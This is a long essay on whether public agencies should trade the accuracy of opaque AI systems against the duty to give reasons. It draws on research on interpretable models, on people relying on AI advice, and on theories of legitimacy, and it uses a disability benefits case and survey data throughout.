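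The accuracy gap tends to grow when facts matter in combination. The generalised additive model, a popular kind of interpretable model, calculates a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up. It can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, but it can't represent a back injury that matters only if the person also does heavy work, unless engineers add a term for that combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (June 2026) says that such models lose accuracy when complicated combinations dominate, but remain competitive on data in tables, especially small tables.

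Two methods from 2026 nearly close the gap by adding a readable last step to an opaque model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (February 2026) describes a method that predicts each case from a weighted average of past cases' outcomes and shows the weights. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the opaque model it builds on. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) describes a method that fits one simple formula to the whole dataset, then corrects it using past cases similar to the new one. This gives each person a formula in which each fact adds or subtracts a definite amount. Over 386 evaluations, the method trailed an opaque foundation model by 1.1 percentage points.

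In the October method, however, the opaque model chooses which past cases are similar, and the formula approximates that model's predictions. A claimant could learn how many points she lost because of the physiotherapist's report, but not why the system compared her with people who recovered quickly instead of people who relapsed. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain how the method selects cases or arrives at its coefficients. Such a model is still opaque by the strict definition.

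An agency that wants a fully interpretable model may have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two categories, such as grant or refuse, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reveal which would perform best. An agency that tries only one method could easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by not using an opaque model. The study did not test opaque models, so its results do not measure that loss.

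### Images, free text and long files

The accuracy gap is plainly large for images if a person must be able to follow the whole process, because no short scoring formula can turn millions of pixels into a diagnosis. *Interpretable Machine Learning* claimed in 2021 that neural networks which classify images by comparing them with known cases can be as accurate as ordinary ones. A doctor could look at the cases such a network used, but could not follow how it calculated their similarity to the new image.

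Free text presents the same problem. A score based on word counts might pick up "relapse" in a claimant's file, but it would not register that the relapse came after the physiotherapist's report and made it out of date. A language model that reads all two hundred pages can make that connection. A simple model can do so only if somebody first turns the file into a table with a column for whether the evidence is still current.

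A language model could fill in the table and cite a page for each entry, and the agency could then decide the claim by applying a published rule to the table. The claimant still couldn't follow how the model read her file, but she could check each entry against the cited page. This would recover much of the lost accuracy as long as the agency knew in advance which facts mattered.

### When nobody can list the criteria in advance

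For some decisions, nobody knows in advance what would make the decision good, so decision-makers have to discover it. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz use these open-ended cases to challenge the self-advocacy argument for the right to explanation. They say an explanation helps people argue their own case only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, and that this conflict already exists in human decisions and has a parallel in AI. They conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions systematically worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right on its own. They think that when organisations do owe full explanations, it is for reasons of legality,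 fairness or trust.

Hiring seems to fit this argument. Suppose a manager needs someone to run a product that does not exist yet. Years of good and bad hires have taught her to recognise promising candidates by signs she can only half describe. If she rejects an applicant, she could cite his lack of management experience, which he can check, but that isn't why she rejected him. She could say that he seemed incurious, which is what she thought, but he can't verify it. Or she could commit beforehand to judging only experience and test scores. Her explanation would then be honest and checkable, but she would miss the people only her judgment would have picked out.

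The firm cannot easily tell whether she would miss anyone, because it sees how the people it hired turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done. She may be favoring people who resemble her when she thinks she is spotting curiosity, and a system trained on her choices could learn the same preference. Readable criteria can also improve decisions, as they did when New York's engineers found faults in the manhole data. Cordasco and Véliz show that a conflict with accuracy is possible, but an employer that relies on their argument should have evidence that its unexplained judgments are more accurate.

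A benefit rule fixed by statute is different because the agency has no better criterion to discover. If the law gives the benefit to people who cannot stand for twenty minutes, the agency would break the law by using a system that made payment depend on some other pattern found among deserving claimants. An official can cite the rule and the evidence that the claimant does not meet it, and this explanation can be honest and checkable with no loss of accuracy.

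But the statute does not specify how to establish whether someone can stand for twenty minutes. Claimants have good days and bad days, and reports contradict each other. An opaque system might learn to weigh this evidence more accurately than any method an assessor could explain, so some of the conflict between accuracy and interpretability may return. It would be narrower than in hiring, because everyone would at least know what the evidence was supposed to show.

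Clear rules do not guarantee a useful explanation either. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026), explicit rules decided whether to refuse a request, and language models explained the refusals. An explanation could describe the rules faithfully and still not show the person how to get a different result.

### Accurate systems and the people who use them

In many agencies a person makes the final decision, and a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. Buijsman collects several experiments on this. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They gave an answer, saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. The experimenters paid extra for correct answers. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% of the time with it. When they disagreed with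 the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

These figures are somewhat puzzling. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever a participant and the system disagreed, one of them was right. If the system was right about 86% of the reviews participants saw, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, switching in 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy by eight or nine percentage points. Perhaps they switched on the wrong reviews, or perhaps the system did worse on this particular set. The experiment is stronger evidence that people fail to benefit from good advice than that good advice harms them.

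People can also rely on a system too much. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that the better system made them careless. The more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves.

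In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, telling people that a system was less accurate only slightly reduced how often they agreed with it. They agreed 81% of the time when they thought it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they thought it was 60% accurate.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people decide when to trust a system. Showing people which factors influenced an output has usually made little or no difference. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have worked better in a few studies. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, participants solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after it began making more mistakes.

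Buijsman concludes that agencies should keep a system's output separate from the final decision. But a manager could use the same experiments to argue for removing people from the process. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 2 files out of 100 and the official in 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the official kept her own view in 72% of disagreements, as the participants did with the hotel reviews, the agency would make about 8 mistakes in every 100 files, compared with 2 if the system decided alone.

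As agencies remove people from individual decisions, those decisions become only as accurate as the system that makes them. Explanations can no longer improve them by helping an official know when to disagree with the system, but they could still help engineers correct its mistakes. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose. A benefits agency could have senior assessors decide a random sample of claims again and discover that it was wrongly refusing people. Without an explanation, though, it might not know what to fix, or which claimants outside the sample it had also wrongly refused.

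## Why an accurate decision might still be illegitimate without reasons

Suppose the benefits agency's system never makes a mistake but still gives no reasons. The woman with the bad back can no longer complain that the agency is hiding a mistake from her. If she still has a complaint, it must be that the agency has no right to decide her claim without giving reasons, which would make the decision illegitimate even though it is correct.

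*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. *Pure instrumentalists* judge a procedure's legitimacy only by how well it achieves aims such as reducing crime or increasing wellbeing. *Pure proceduralists* think that people rarely know the ideal result in advance, so they look for merits in the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it. *Mixed* views consider both the results and the procedure.

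A pure instrumentalist judges a way of deciding claims only by its results, and so would consider the infallible system about as legitimate as one can be. Those results can include the anxiety and ruined plans of a claimant who doesn't understand the decision. But on this view reasons are valuable only for their effects, so withholding them is objectionable only if it does harm.

Whether a proceduralist would accept decisions by an AI that people cannot understand depends on what they require of a procedure. They would reject the AI if people must be able to follow the process and take part in it. But if consistent and impartial treatment is enough, the AI easily meets the requirement, because it does not favour friends or get tired.

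Danaher prefers a mixed view because caring only about results or only about procedure has odd implications. The first could justify treating witnesses cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate, and the second could justify a respectful process that plainly led to terrible decisions. But a mixed view leaves open how much understanding a given gain in accuracy is worth, so two people who hold mixed views could still disagree about the silent system.

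### Why knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule

Danaher models his argument on an older one about whether the wise should govern. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), breaks the case for rule by the wise, or *epistocracy*, into three claims: political questions have right answers, a few people know those answers much better than others do, and their knowledge is a strong moral reason to give them power. Estlund thinks democrats are wrong to rest their case on denying that there are right answers or that some people know more. He thinks the better objection, which he puts as "Who will know the knowers?", is that no expert's credentials are clear enough for all reasonable citizens to accept.

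Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should have power because they have knowledge. A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its power needs another justification. Estlund thinks that justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, but many mistaken views do. So even if the pope could communicate directly with God, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

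Accuracy still matters in Estlund's account. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally by giving no one any influence over the result. Under his theory, *epistemic proceduralism*, democratic laws bind people partly because democracy tends to make better decisions than chance would. He allows that more accurate procedures may exist, but argues that democracy is the most accurate of those acceptable to all qualified points of view.

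Estlund's objection seems weaker against a benefits system than against a philosopher-king, because anyone can look up a published error rate, while citizens will always dispute who understands justice. But this error rate only measures how often the system disagrees with senior assessors, so a claimant who reasonably thinks the assessors are too harsh on back pain has the same grounds for doubting the system.

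*Authority and Expertise* gives a different reason for caution that does not depend on what citizens can accept. An expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying the expert does not expose those people to very similar problems. Officials who are bad at judging claims may also be bad at judging whether the AI system that replaced them still works.

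The political philosopher Jason Brennan has a good reply to Estlund, which *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes. Brennan agrees that superior knowledge does not entitle anyone to power. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", the idea that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. An instrumentalist could argue on the claimant's behalf that if officials make far more mistakes than a system would, she can fairly ask why she should have to submit to the officials. This gives her a strong complaint against them, but she might still have a complaint against the system.

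### The threat of algocracy

An *algocracy*, as Danaher uses the word, is a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. It need not involve machines seizing power. Estlund was worried about a permanent elite, but people can also defer to a source because it does better on one kind of decision, and that source can be software. Danaher's argument has two premises:

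1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and understanding.

Therefore, growing reliance on these systems threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. Workers used to shelve books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware, so they could learn where things were. In some warehouses an algorithm now assigns each item to wherever there is room, which is more efficient. The workers know what the arrangement is for, but no one could keep track of it, so they need directions from the software to find anything.

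Danaher says that citizens need more than a general assurance that a decision method works. If a tax authority uses a complicated algorithm to choose whom to investigate, it is not enough for taxpayers to know that it picks out likely evaders. In his view, a state that respects its citizens as moral equals cannot coerce them on that basis alone. They need to be able to examine and criticise the factors that make the algorithm work, though not every detail of the computation.

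If Danaher is right, the agency would have to give reasons for its procedure and also reveal what kinds of evidence lead to refusals. People could then object if, say, the system counted missed appointments against claimants who were too ill to travel. Danaher doesn't explain at length why equality requires this much. The case for it is clearer for benefits and taxes than for warehouses, where a worker who cannot find a kettle has not lost her income or come under investigation.

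The second premise is partly a prediction about technology. Danaher expects understanding to decline because of secrecy, machine learning, and engineers' practice of building new algorithms on top of old ones until no one can follow how they all interact. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that many systems use simpler models and that researchers have promising ways to explain complex ones. How far this helps depends on how much more accurate the systems people cannot understand are than the ones they can.

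Danaher nevertheless argues against simply resisting these systems. They are already so common that removing them would be hard, and they do much good. Understaffed tax authorities can use them to find evasion that would otherwise take money from public services. They may also make procedures fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion, and he suspects that some opponents prefer human judgment because it tends to favour people like them. Danaher does not fully endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem.

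Danaher is not much more hopeful about keeping the systems and restoring people's understanding. A law could require human review, but reviewers cannot assess a system that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to defer to them, which brings back epistocracy. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might not help either, because people could end up deferring to it. In chess teams of people and computers, top players could even be a disadvantage because they overruled the machine too readily. Danaher thinks the best hope is some combination of mandatory review and technology that improves human understanding.

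This willingness to compromise is hard to reconcile with the first premise, that legitimate procedures *must* allow participation and understanding. If that is a strict requirement, greater accuracy cannot make an opaque system legitimate, though it might justify using an illegitimate one. But when Danaher discusses resistance, he treats opacity as one drawback to be weighed against a system's benefits. On this weaker reading, the argument shows that opacity is a reason against using a system, but not a decisive one.

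### What the public must be able to check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that nobody can exercise power legitimately if others cannot see how they use it. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same to you. The powerful must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. Lazar calls the last two conditions "legitimacy" and "authority", but both are part of legitimacy in the broad sense of rightful power.

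Both also depend on what Lazar calls the *publicity requirement*, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful are meeting these conditions. One reason is that people cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot tell when officials exceed them. Another is that equality depends partly on people being able to see it. Lazar thinks that if you cannot tell whether the powerful are treating you as an equal, they are not.

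A further reason is that authorising someone to use power is like giving consent. People must know what they are agreeing to, and others must be able to find out that they agreed. Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer chooses them secretly at random and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She says she is a constable but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority, even though it meant to.

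Lazar thinks the publicity requirement creates a duty to explain that is owed mainly to the community as a whole, rather than to the refused claimant. When someone exercises power illegitimately but reaches the right result, the person affected often has no valid complaint, while everyone else does. So in the case of the infallible system, the claimant's fellow citizens might have a stronger complaint than she does.

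The powerful can also meet the requirement by explaining individual decisions or the system that produces them, depending on how much is at stake and what is feasible. An explanation of the system should cover the rules it applies, the evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike and who is responsible for it. It should also cover whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision, and whether engineers chose arbitrarily between equally good models. Sometimes explaining these things privately to the public's representatives is enough.

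On Lazar's account, an agency that explained its system to parliament but gave claimants no reasons would still deny them due process. Due process is one of the standards that the public must be able to check, and it includes letting a person who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. Complete openness about the system would only let the public see that the agency denies claimants this. So the claimant's right to reasons seems to come from due process, and publicity lets everyone see whether the agency respects it.

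Critics object that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose the treatment that works best, even if nobody knows why it works. Lazar accepts the example but says it is special because clinical trials can test the treatment, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want their patients to get better. By contrast, the benefits agency's refusals are hard to test, and the agency saves money by refusing people.

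Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person does not seem fully in charge of her own life. The comparison is a little unfair to a system with a good record, because the horoscope reader has only been lucky, while the agency's voters could have evidence that their system works. A fairer comparison would be to someone who always follows the advice of a brilliant friend who never explains it. She acts sensibly, but Lazar could still say she governs herself less than someone who understands her own choices.

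### Who gave the decision-maker its power

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think much of the debate focuses on the wrong question. Accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power, whereas legitimacy concerns why that person is entitled to it. A careful investor would manage a wasteful friend's money better than the friend does, but that doesn't entitle the investor to manage it.

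They recognise that theorists such as Richard Arneson, Joseph Raz and Christopher Wellman base legitimacy on results, but they think this leaves a complaint unanswered, because good results can justify using power without making it legitimate. For example, the apartheid government in South Africa was right to enforce its laws against murder, but this did not entitle it to rule. An instrumentalist could reply that being entitled to power just means using it better than any available alternative would. On that view, the friend's case is misleading, perhaps because people value controlling their own money, so losing that control would itself be a bad result.

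Consent could supply the entitlement in minor matters but rarely does in important ones. People cannot give informed consent to a system they do not understand, and they cannot consent freely without a reasonable alternative, like the disability claimant who has only one agency to apply to. Public reason, the Rawlsian idea behind Maclure's argument, works better for basic rights than for details. For instance, reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one more crime, and shared principles may not settle the question.

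Stone and Mittelstadt therefore favour democratic authorisation. Democracy reconciles power with equality by giving every citizen the same influence over who holds power and on what terms. This requires fair elections, informed voters and ways to challenge decisions, including appeals. Voters need not settle technical questions. Parliaments could regulate automated systems as they regulate insurers, who set premiums within legal limits. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, so they confer only partial legitimacy.

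This approach helps identify power that nobody granted. A benefits agency may have the legal power to decide claims, but the company that builds its system does not. If the company's engineers decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in return for fewer wrongful payments, they are making policy without permission. But democratic authorisation does not require the system to be interpretable. If parliament knowingly approves an opaque system and people can appeal, the agency may owe reasons only because the law or the appeal requires them.

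Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws a related distinction between alignment and recognised authority. An aligned system safely pursues the right objectives, but people may still reject the authority of those who chose them. Social media companies gave millions of people new ways to speak and organise, yet still faced a public backlash over their authority to govern public debate. Abiri suggests that where nobody can explain individual outputs, institutions could publish stable principles for the system, send short letters giving reasons when the stakes are high, and offer a reliable review.

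Abiri writes about *perceived legitimacy*, people's belief that power over them is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief, but Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating it as proof that the power is rightful. Volkswagen and Enron had excellent reputations until people learned what they had been doing. An opaque system makes such misplaced trust more likely, and people tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day.

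### Whether a machine can fail in a duty

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make government illegitimate, but not by itself. When human rulers hide their reasoning, the problem is that they go on to breach their obligations to the public and violate its rights. Algorithmic rulers do not seem to have these obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore needs a new argument.

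This is partly right. If a machine has no duties, it cannot wrong the claimant by failing to give reasons. But the claimant's complaint is against the agency, which does have duties, so the reply to Taylor's comparison with the cloud applies here too.

Volkov's argument is strongest against a government run entirely by algorithms, with no person or institution behind them. Even there it could support the opposite conclusion, because a ruler that owes its subjects nothing sounds worse than one that sometimes breaches its duties to them. Volkov's point still clarifies the argument against opaque systems, because it means critics must say which duty the agency breaches and to whom it is owed.

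### When citizens vote for the silent system

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to let an opaque system decide benefit claims. The government publishes evidence that officials get 10 in every 100 claims wrong, while the system gets 2 wrong. It also tells voters that nobody will be able to explain why the system refuses a particular person. After a long and fair debate, 60% vote in favour. A month later, the system refuses the woman with the bad back, who voted against it.

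A pure instrumentalist thinks the refusal is legitimate because the system makes fewer errors, not because people voted for it. On this view, the system would have been just as justified if a minister had imposed it by decree, unless the vote itself had further benefits. Many people will find this hard to accept, but the instrumentalist can reply that if the vote had gone the other way, the agency would have decided eight more claims in every hundred wrongly, and knowing that voters had chosen this would have done little to help those claimants.

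The vote gives this system stronger democratic support than almost any real system has, since the voters had equal influence and knew what they were choosing. But Stone and Mittelstadt also want people to be able to challenge decisions. If the scheme allows no appeals, the vote makes it only partly legitimate. If a person decides each appeal afresh, the claimant can still get a decision with reasons.

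Estlund's theory implies that a law can bind people even when it is unjust. His example is a citizen who has to pay an unfairly high tax because a properly working democracy passed it after hearing her objections. The claimant is similarly bound by the law that set up the system, because she had her say before the vote. But she has had no chance to object to the refusal itself. She can accept that the law binds her and still say that the agency misapplied it to her back condition.

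Danaher would presumably still see a threat. The voters took part in choosing the system but not in its decisions, and they know its purpose and error rate but not the factors it relies on. The system partly meets Lazar's requirements. The voters gave informed permission, at least in the sense that they knew what information they would lack. To be able to withdraw that permission, they would need regular independent audits that could show whether the system had got worse. The claimant would still lack due process. On Volkov's view the system breaches no duty, but the agency that operates it or the government that proposed it may still have breached one.

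Much then depends on who holds the right to reasons. If the agency owes explanations mainly to the community, an informed vote and regular audits provide much of what it owes. If it owes them to the claimant, as Vredenburgh's account implies, the majority cannot release the agency from its duty, just as most of a bank's customers cannot vote to cancel the bank's debt to one of them. The claimant's complaint would look weaker if she had voted for the system herself, but she might have supported it as national policy without agreeing to give up her own claim to reasons.

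## How to weigh errors avoided against reasons lost

The benefits agency may owe every claimant reasons, but it also owes money to everyone with a valid claim, and a less accurate system will wrongly refuse more of these people. If the agency cannot both give reasons and minimize mistakes, it needs a rule for choosing between them.

Error rates alone do not show how much is at stake in that choice. Some people whom a system wrongly refuses will appeal and win, and reasons make that easier.

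### Counting the mistakes that survive an appeal

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency receives 10,000 valid claims. An interpretable score wrongly refuses 800 of them and an opaque system 500, so the opaque system makes 300 fewer errors before appeals. The score comes with reasons, and 40% of the people it wrongly refuses win on appeal. People refused by the opaque system have to appeal without knowing the grounds, and only 10% win.

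| System (invented) | Wrongly refused at first | Win on appeal | Stay refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable score | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Opaque system | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Improved opaque system | 200 | 20 | 180 |

After appeals, the opaque system's advantage shrinks from 300 people to 30. If engineers improve it until it wrongly refuses only 200 people, the advantage is 300 again.

More generally, suppose the score wrongly refuses *a* people and a fraction *p* of them win on appeal, while the opaque system wrongly refuses *b* people and a fraction *q* win. The opaque system leaves fewer people wrongly refused only if

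*b*(1 − *q*) < *a*(1 − *p*)

With the appeal rates above, *b* has to be less than two-thirds of *a*, or about 533 people. Reasons can therefore make up for the score's lower accuracy while opaque systems are mediocre, but requiring them leads to more errors as those systems improve, assuming the score does not improve too. If a better score wrongly refused only 240 people, 144 would stay refused, fewer than under the improved opaque system. How many errors a requirement for reasons adds depends on the accuracy gap for the task, not on how good AI is in general.

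The result also depends on the appeal rates, which a real agency would have to measure. Buijsman points out that people can correct faulty or missing data if they know what data the agency used, but cannot dispute its reasoning without knowing what it was. An agency with an opaque system could at least show claimants their data. If this raised their success rate from 10% to 25%, the original opaque system would leave 375 people wrongly refused, 105 fewer than the score would. The 40% could also be too optimistic, since a clear letter does little to help someone who is too ill to appeal.

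Winning on appeal is also worse than getting the right decision at the start. Under the score, 320 people wait for money they should already have, compared with 50 under the original opaque system. If waiting is a tenth as bad as never being paid, the opaque system's advantage grows from 30 people to the equivalent of 57.

The agency may be able to avoid the choice by letting only officials refuse claims, as the health insurer does in Buijsman's example. If the officials corrected 40% of the original system's 500 mistakes, 300 people would still be wrongly refused before any appeals, but all of them would have reasons. The agency would have to pay for those officials, and the conflict remains where human review is too slow or too expensive, or where the goods are scarce.

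### Four rules for choosing

An agency facing this conflict could adopt one of four rules:

1. *Reasons first.* The agency gives reasons, however many mistakes this causes.
2. *Threshold.* The agency gives reasons unless doing without them would prevent more than a set amount of error.
3. *Exchange rate.* Each mistake avoided is worth a fixed number of unexplained decisions.
4. *Domain.* Accuracy comes first in some areas of life, such as medicine, and reasons come first in others.

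The best argument for putting reasons first is that a right gives people little protection if it disappears whenever others would benefit. An absolute rule is also hard to manipulate. If an agency may stop giving reasons once its figures show a large enough gain, it has a motive to produce such figures, especially if it saves money by refusing people.

The rule of putting reasons first does worst in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London, whose work Buijsman discusses, argues that when doctors do not understand what causes a disease, preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. If an opaque system would catch a hundred cases of sepsis that an interpretable one would miss, a hospital that followed the rule would have to leave those patients untreated. One reason for wanting explanations is to catch mistakes, so the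 rule partly defeats its own purpose when it leads to more of them.

A threshold avoids this result while still treating reasons as a right. Similarly, a fire crew may break down a neighbour's door to reach a child but not to save a sofa. Suppose the agency may stop giving reasons only if this would spare at least 100 people from an error for every 10,000 valid claims. It would then keep the score if the opaque system spared 30 people, but replace it if the improved system spared 300.

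If the threshold is 100 people spared a wrongful refusal, the agency has to leave 99 people wrongly refused when the opaque system would spare only them, but everybody loses their reasons if it would spare one more. Any threshold will look arbitrary, although the agency could soften the change by offering a fresh human decision to anyone who appeals after it adopts the opaque system.

An exchange rate between wrongful and unexplained refusals has no such abrupt cutoff. The agency has to count everyone who would be refused without reasons, including people it rightly refuses. Suppose it receives 4,000 invalid claims and both systems refuse them all. The original opaque system refuses 4,500 people without reasons and spares 30 people a wrongful refusal, or 150 unexplained refusals for each person spared. The improved system refuses 4,200 and spares 300, or 14 for each person spared. If the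 agency would accept up to 50 unexplained refusals to prevent one wrongful refusal, it would reject the original system and adopt the improved one.

Agencies already make rough trades of this kind when they decide how many caseworkers to employ, and a published rate would make the trades consistent and open to criticism. But a fixed rate lets many small losses outweigh a grave one. A rate of 50 explanations to one avoided error implies that the agency should leave one person destitute to explain refusals to 51 others, some of whom may not care why they were refused. In a hospital, enough explanations would outweigh a life. It is also hard to say where the rate should come from.

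Rules that vary by domain can reflect the different purposes reasons serve. Someone who has had a stroke mainly needs the right treatment, and doctors can often see whether it worked. A refused claimant needs to be able to contest the decision, because nothing that happens later will reveal a mistake. But many decisions belong to two domains, and an agency could classify them under whichever suited it. Disability benefits depend on medical evidence, for example, and a kidney waiting list is part of medical care but also rations scarce organs. Domain rules also don't settle how much accuracy people should give up for reasons within each domain, so they may work best as a way of setting different thresholds.

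### Whether the people who lose could accept the rule

Vredenburgh's test is whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a burden. Whichever system the agency chooses, some people with valid claims will lose money that the other system would have paid them.

Suppose the score wrongly refuses a man whom the opaque system would have paid. He gets his reasons, appeals and loses. He can complain that the agency knew of a system that would have paid him. The agency can reply that using it would have left 4,500 people without reasons while barely reducing the number wrongly refused. That is a fairly good answer if the number would have fallen from 480 to 450, but a poor one if it would have fallen to 180.

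A woman whom the opaque system wrongly refuses, but whom the score would have paid, loses as much money as the man whom the score wrongly refuses. Unlike him, she also doesn't know why she was refused, so her individual complaint is slightly stronger. If the agency had to satisfy whoever had the strongest individual complaint, it would keep the score no matter how many more people the score wrongly refused. This is hard to believe, so the number of people wrongly refused must matter at some point. People whom the opaque system rightly refuses have a weaker complaint, because they have lost an explanation but no money they were owed. But they cannot tell that they were rightly refused, and that is much of what they object to.

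It may be fairer to ask what people could accept before they apply. A person with a valid claim has a 4.8% chance of ending up wrongly refused under the score and a 4.5% chance under the original opaque system. She could reasonably find that improvement too small to justify giving up her right to reasons. The improved system lowers the chance to 1.8%, and insisting on reasons becomes much harder to justify to everyone else who would face the higher risk.

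This reasoning assumes that everyone faces the same risk. If the opaque system makes most of its mistakes on people with rare conditions, those people would get no reasons for decisions and also face a higher risk of refusal, so they could reasonably reject the system even if the average claimant gained. A threshold seems the most defensible of the four rules if it is set separately for each domain and if the agency counts the mistakes that remain after appeals and checks who they affect.

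### What people say they prefer

When people are asked to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain itself, their answers depend heavily on how researchers put the question. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Two nationally representative samples rated the importance of explainability in an accurate AI system at an average of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. Ratings were higher when the decision involved high stakes or a scarce resource. In another study, which varied the system's accuracy from 60% to 90%, participants cared slightly less about explanations as accuracy rose, but the average rating stayed at 3.72 or above.

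In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations more.

The reported statistics imply that the average preference for accuracy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have chosen the explainable side. The slider also favoured accuracy, because a system that is not at all accurate is useless even if people can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it more appealing. People who prefer accuracy on this slider might still keep their reasons if giving them up would only lower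 their risk from 4.8% to 4.5%.

British surveys seem to find the opposite. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that only 10% of respondents said accuracy mattered more than an explanation. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people, just 8% put accuracy first, while 62% wanted an explanation always to accompany a decision. But that 62% apparently includes the 37% who thought humans should always make the decisions. Those respondents were rejecting automated decisions altogether, so their answers don't show how much accuracy they would give up for an explainable system. The question also didn't specify how much providing an explanation would reduce accuracy.

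*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury of 18 people spent five days hearing experts and discussing the trade-off. The jurors then chose among three AI systems for each of four uses. One system was less accurate than human experts but gave a full explanation, another was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

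| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors said accurate medical decisions save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. In recruitment, they saw less need for accuracy because they doubted there was always one best candidate, and they thought feedback would help people improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted offenders to understand what to change. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different domains instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

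The votes support a domain rule, but less strongly than the table suggests. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who might use the systems. The jurors therefore heard from people who stood to gain from accurate medicine, but not from rejected job applicants or defendants. They also seem to have pictured a patient who is offered a kidney. One group compared the decision to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A patient like Tom, whom the system keeps low in the queue, may want to know more.

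Patients do not always put accuracy first either. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients compared descriptions of AI systems that varied in several ways. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. These percentages depend on the options offered, because accuracy will count for little if all the systems are about equally accurate. Still, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions.

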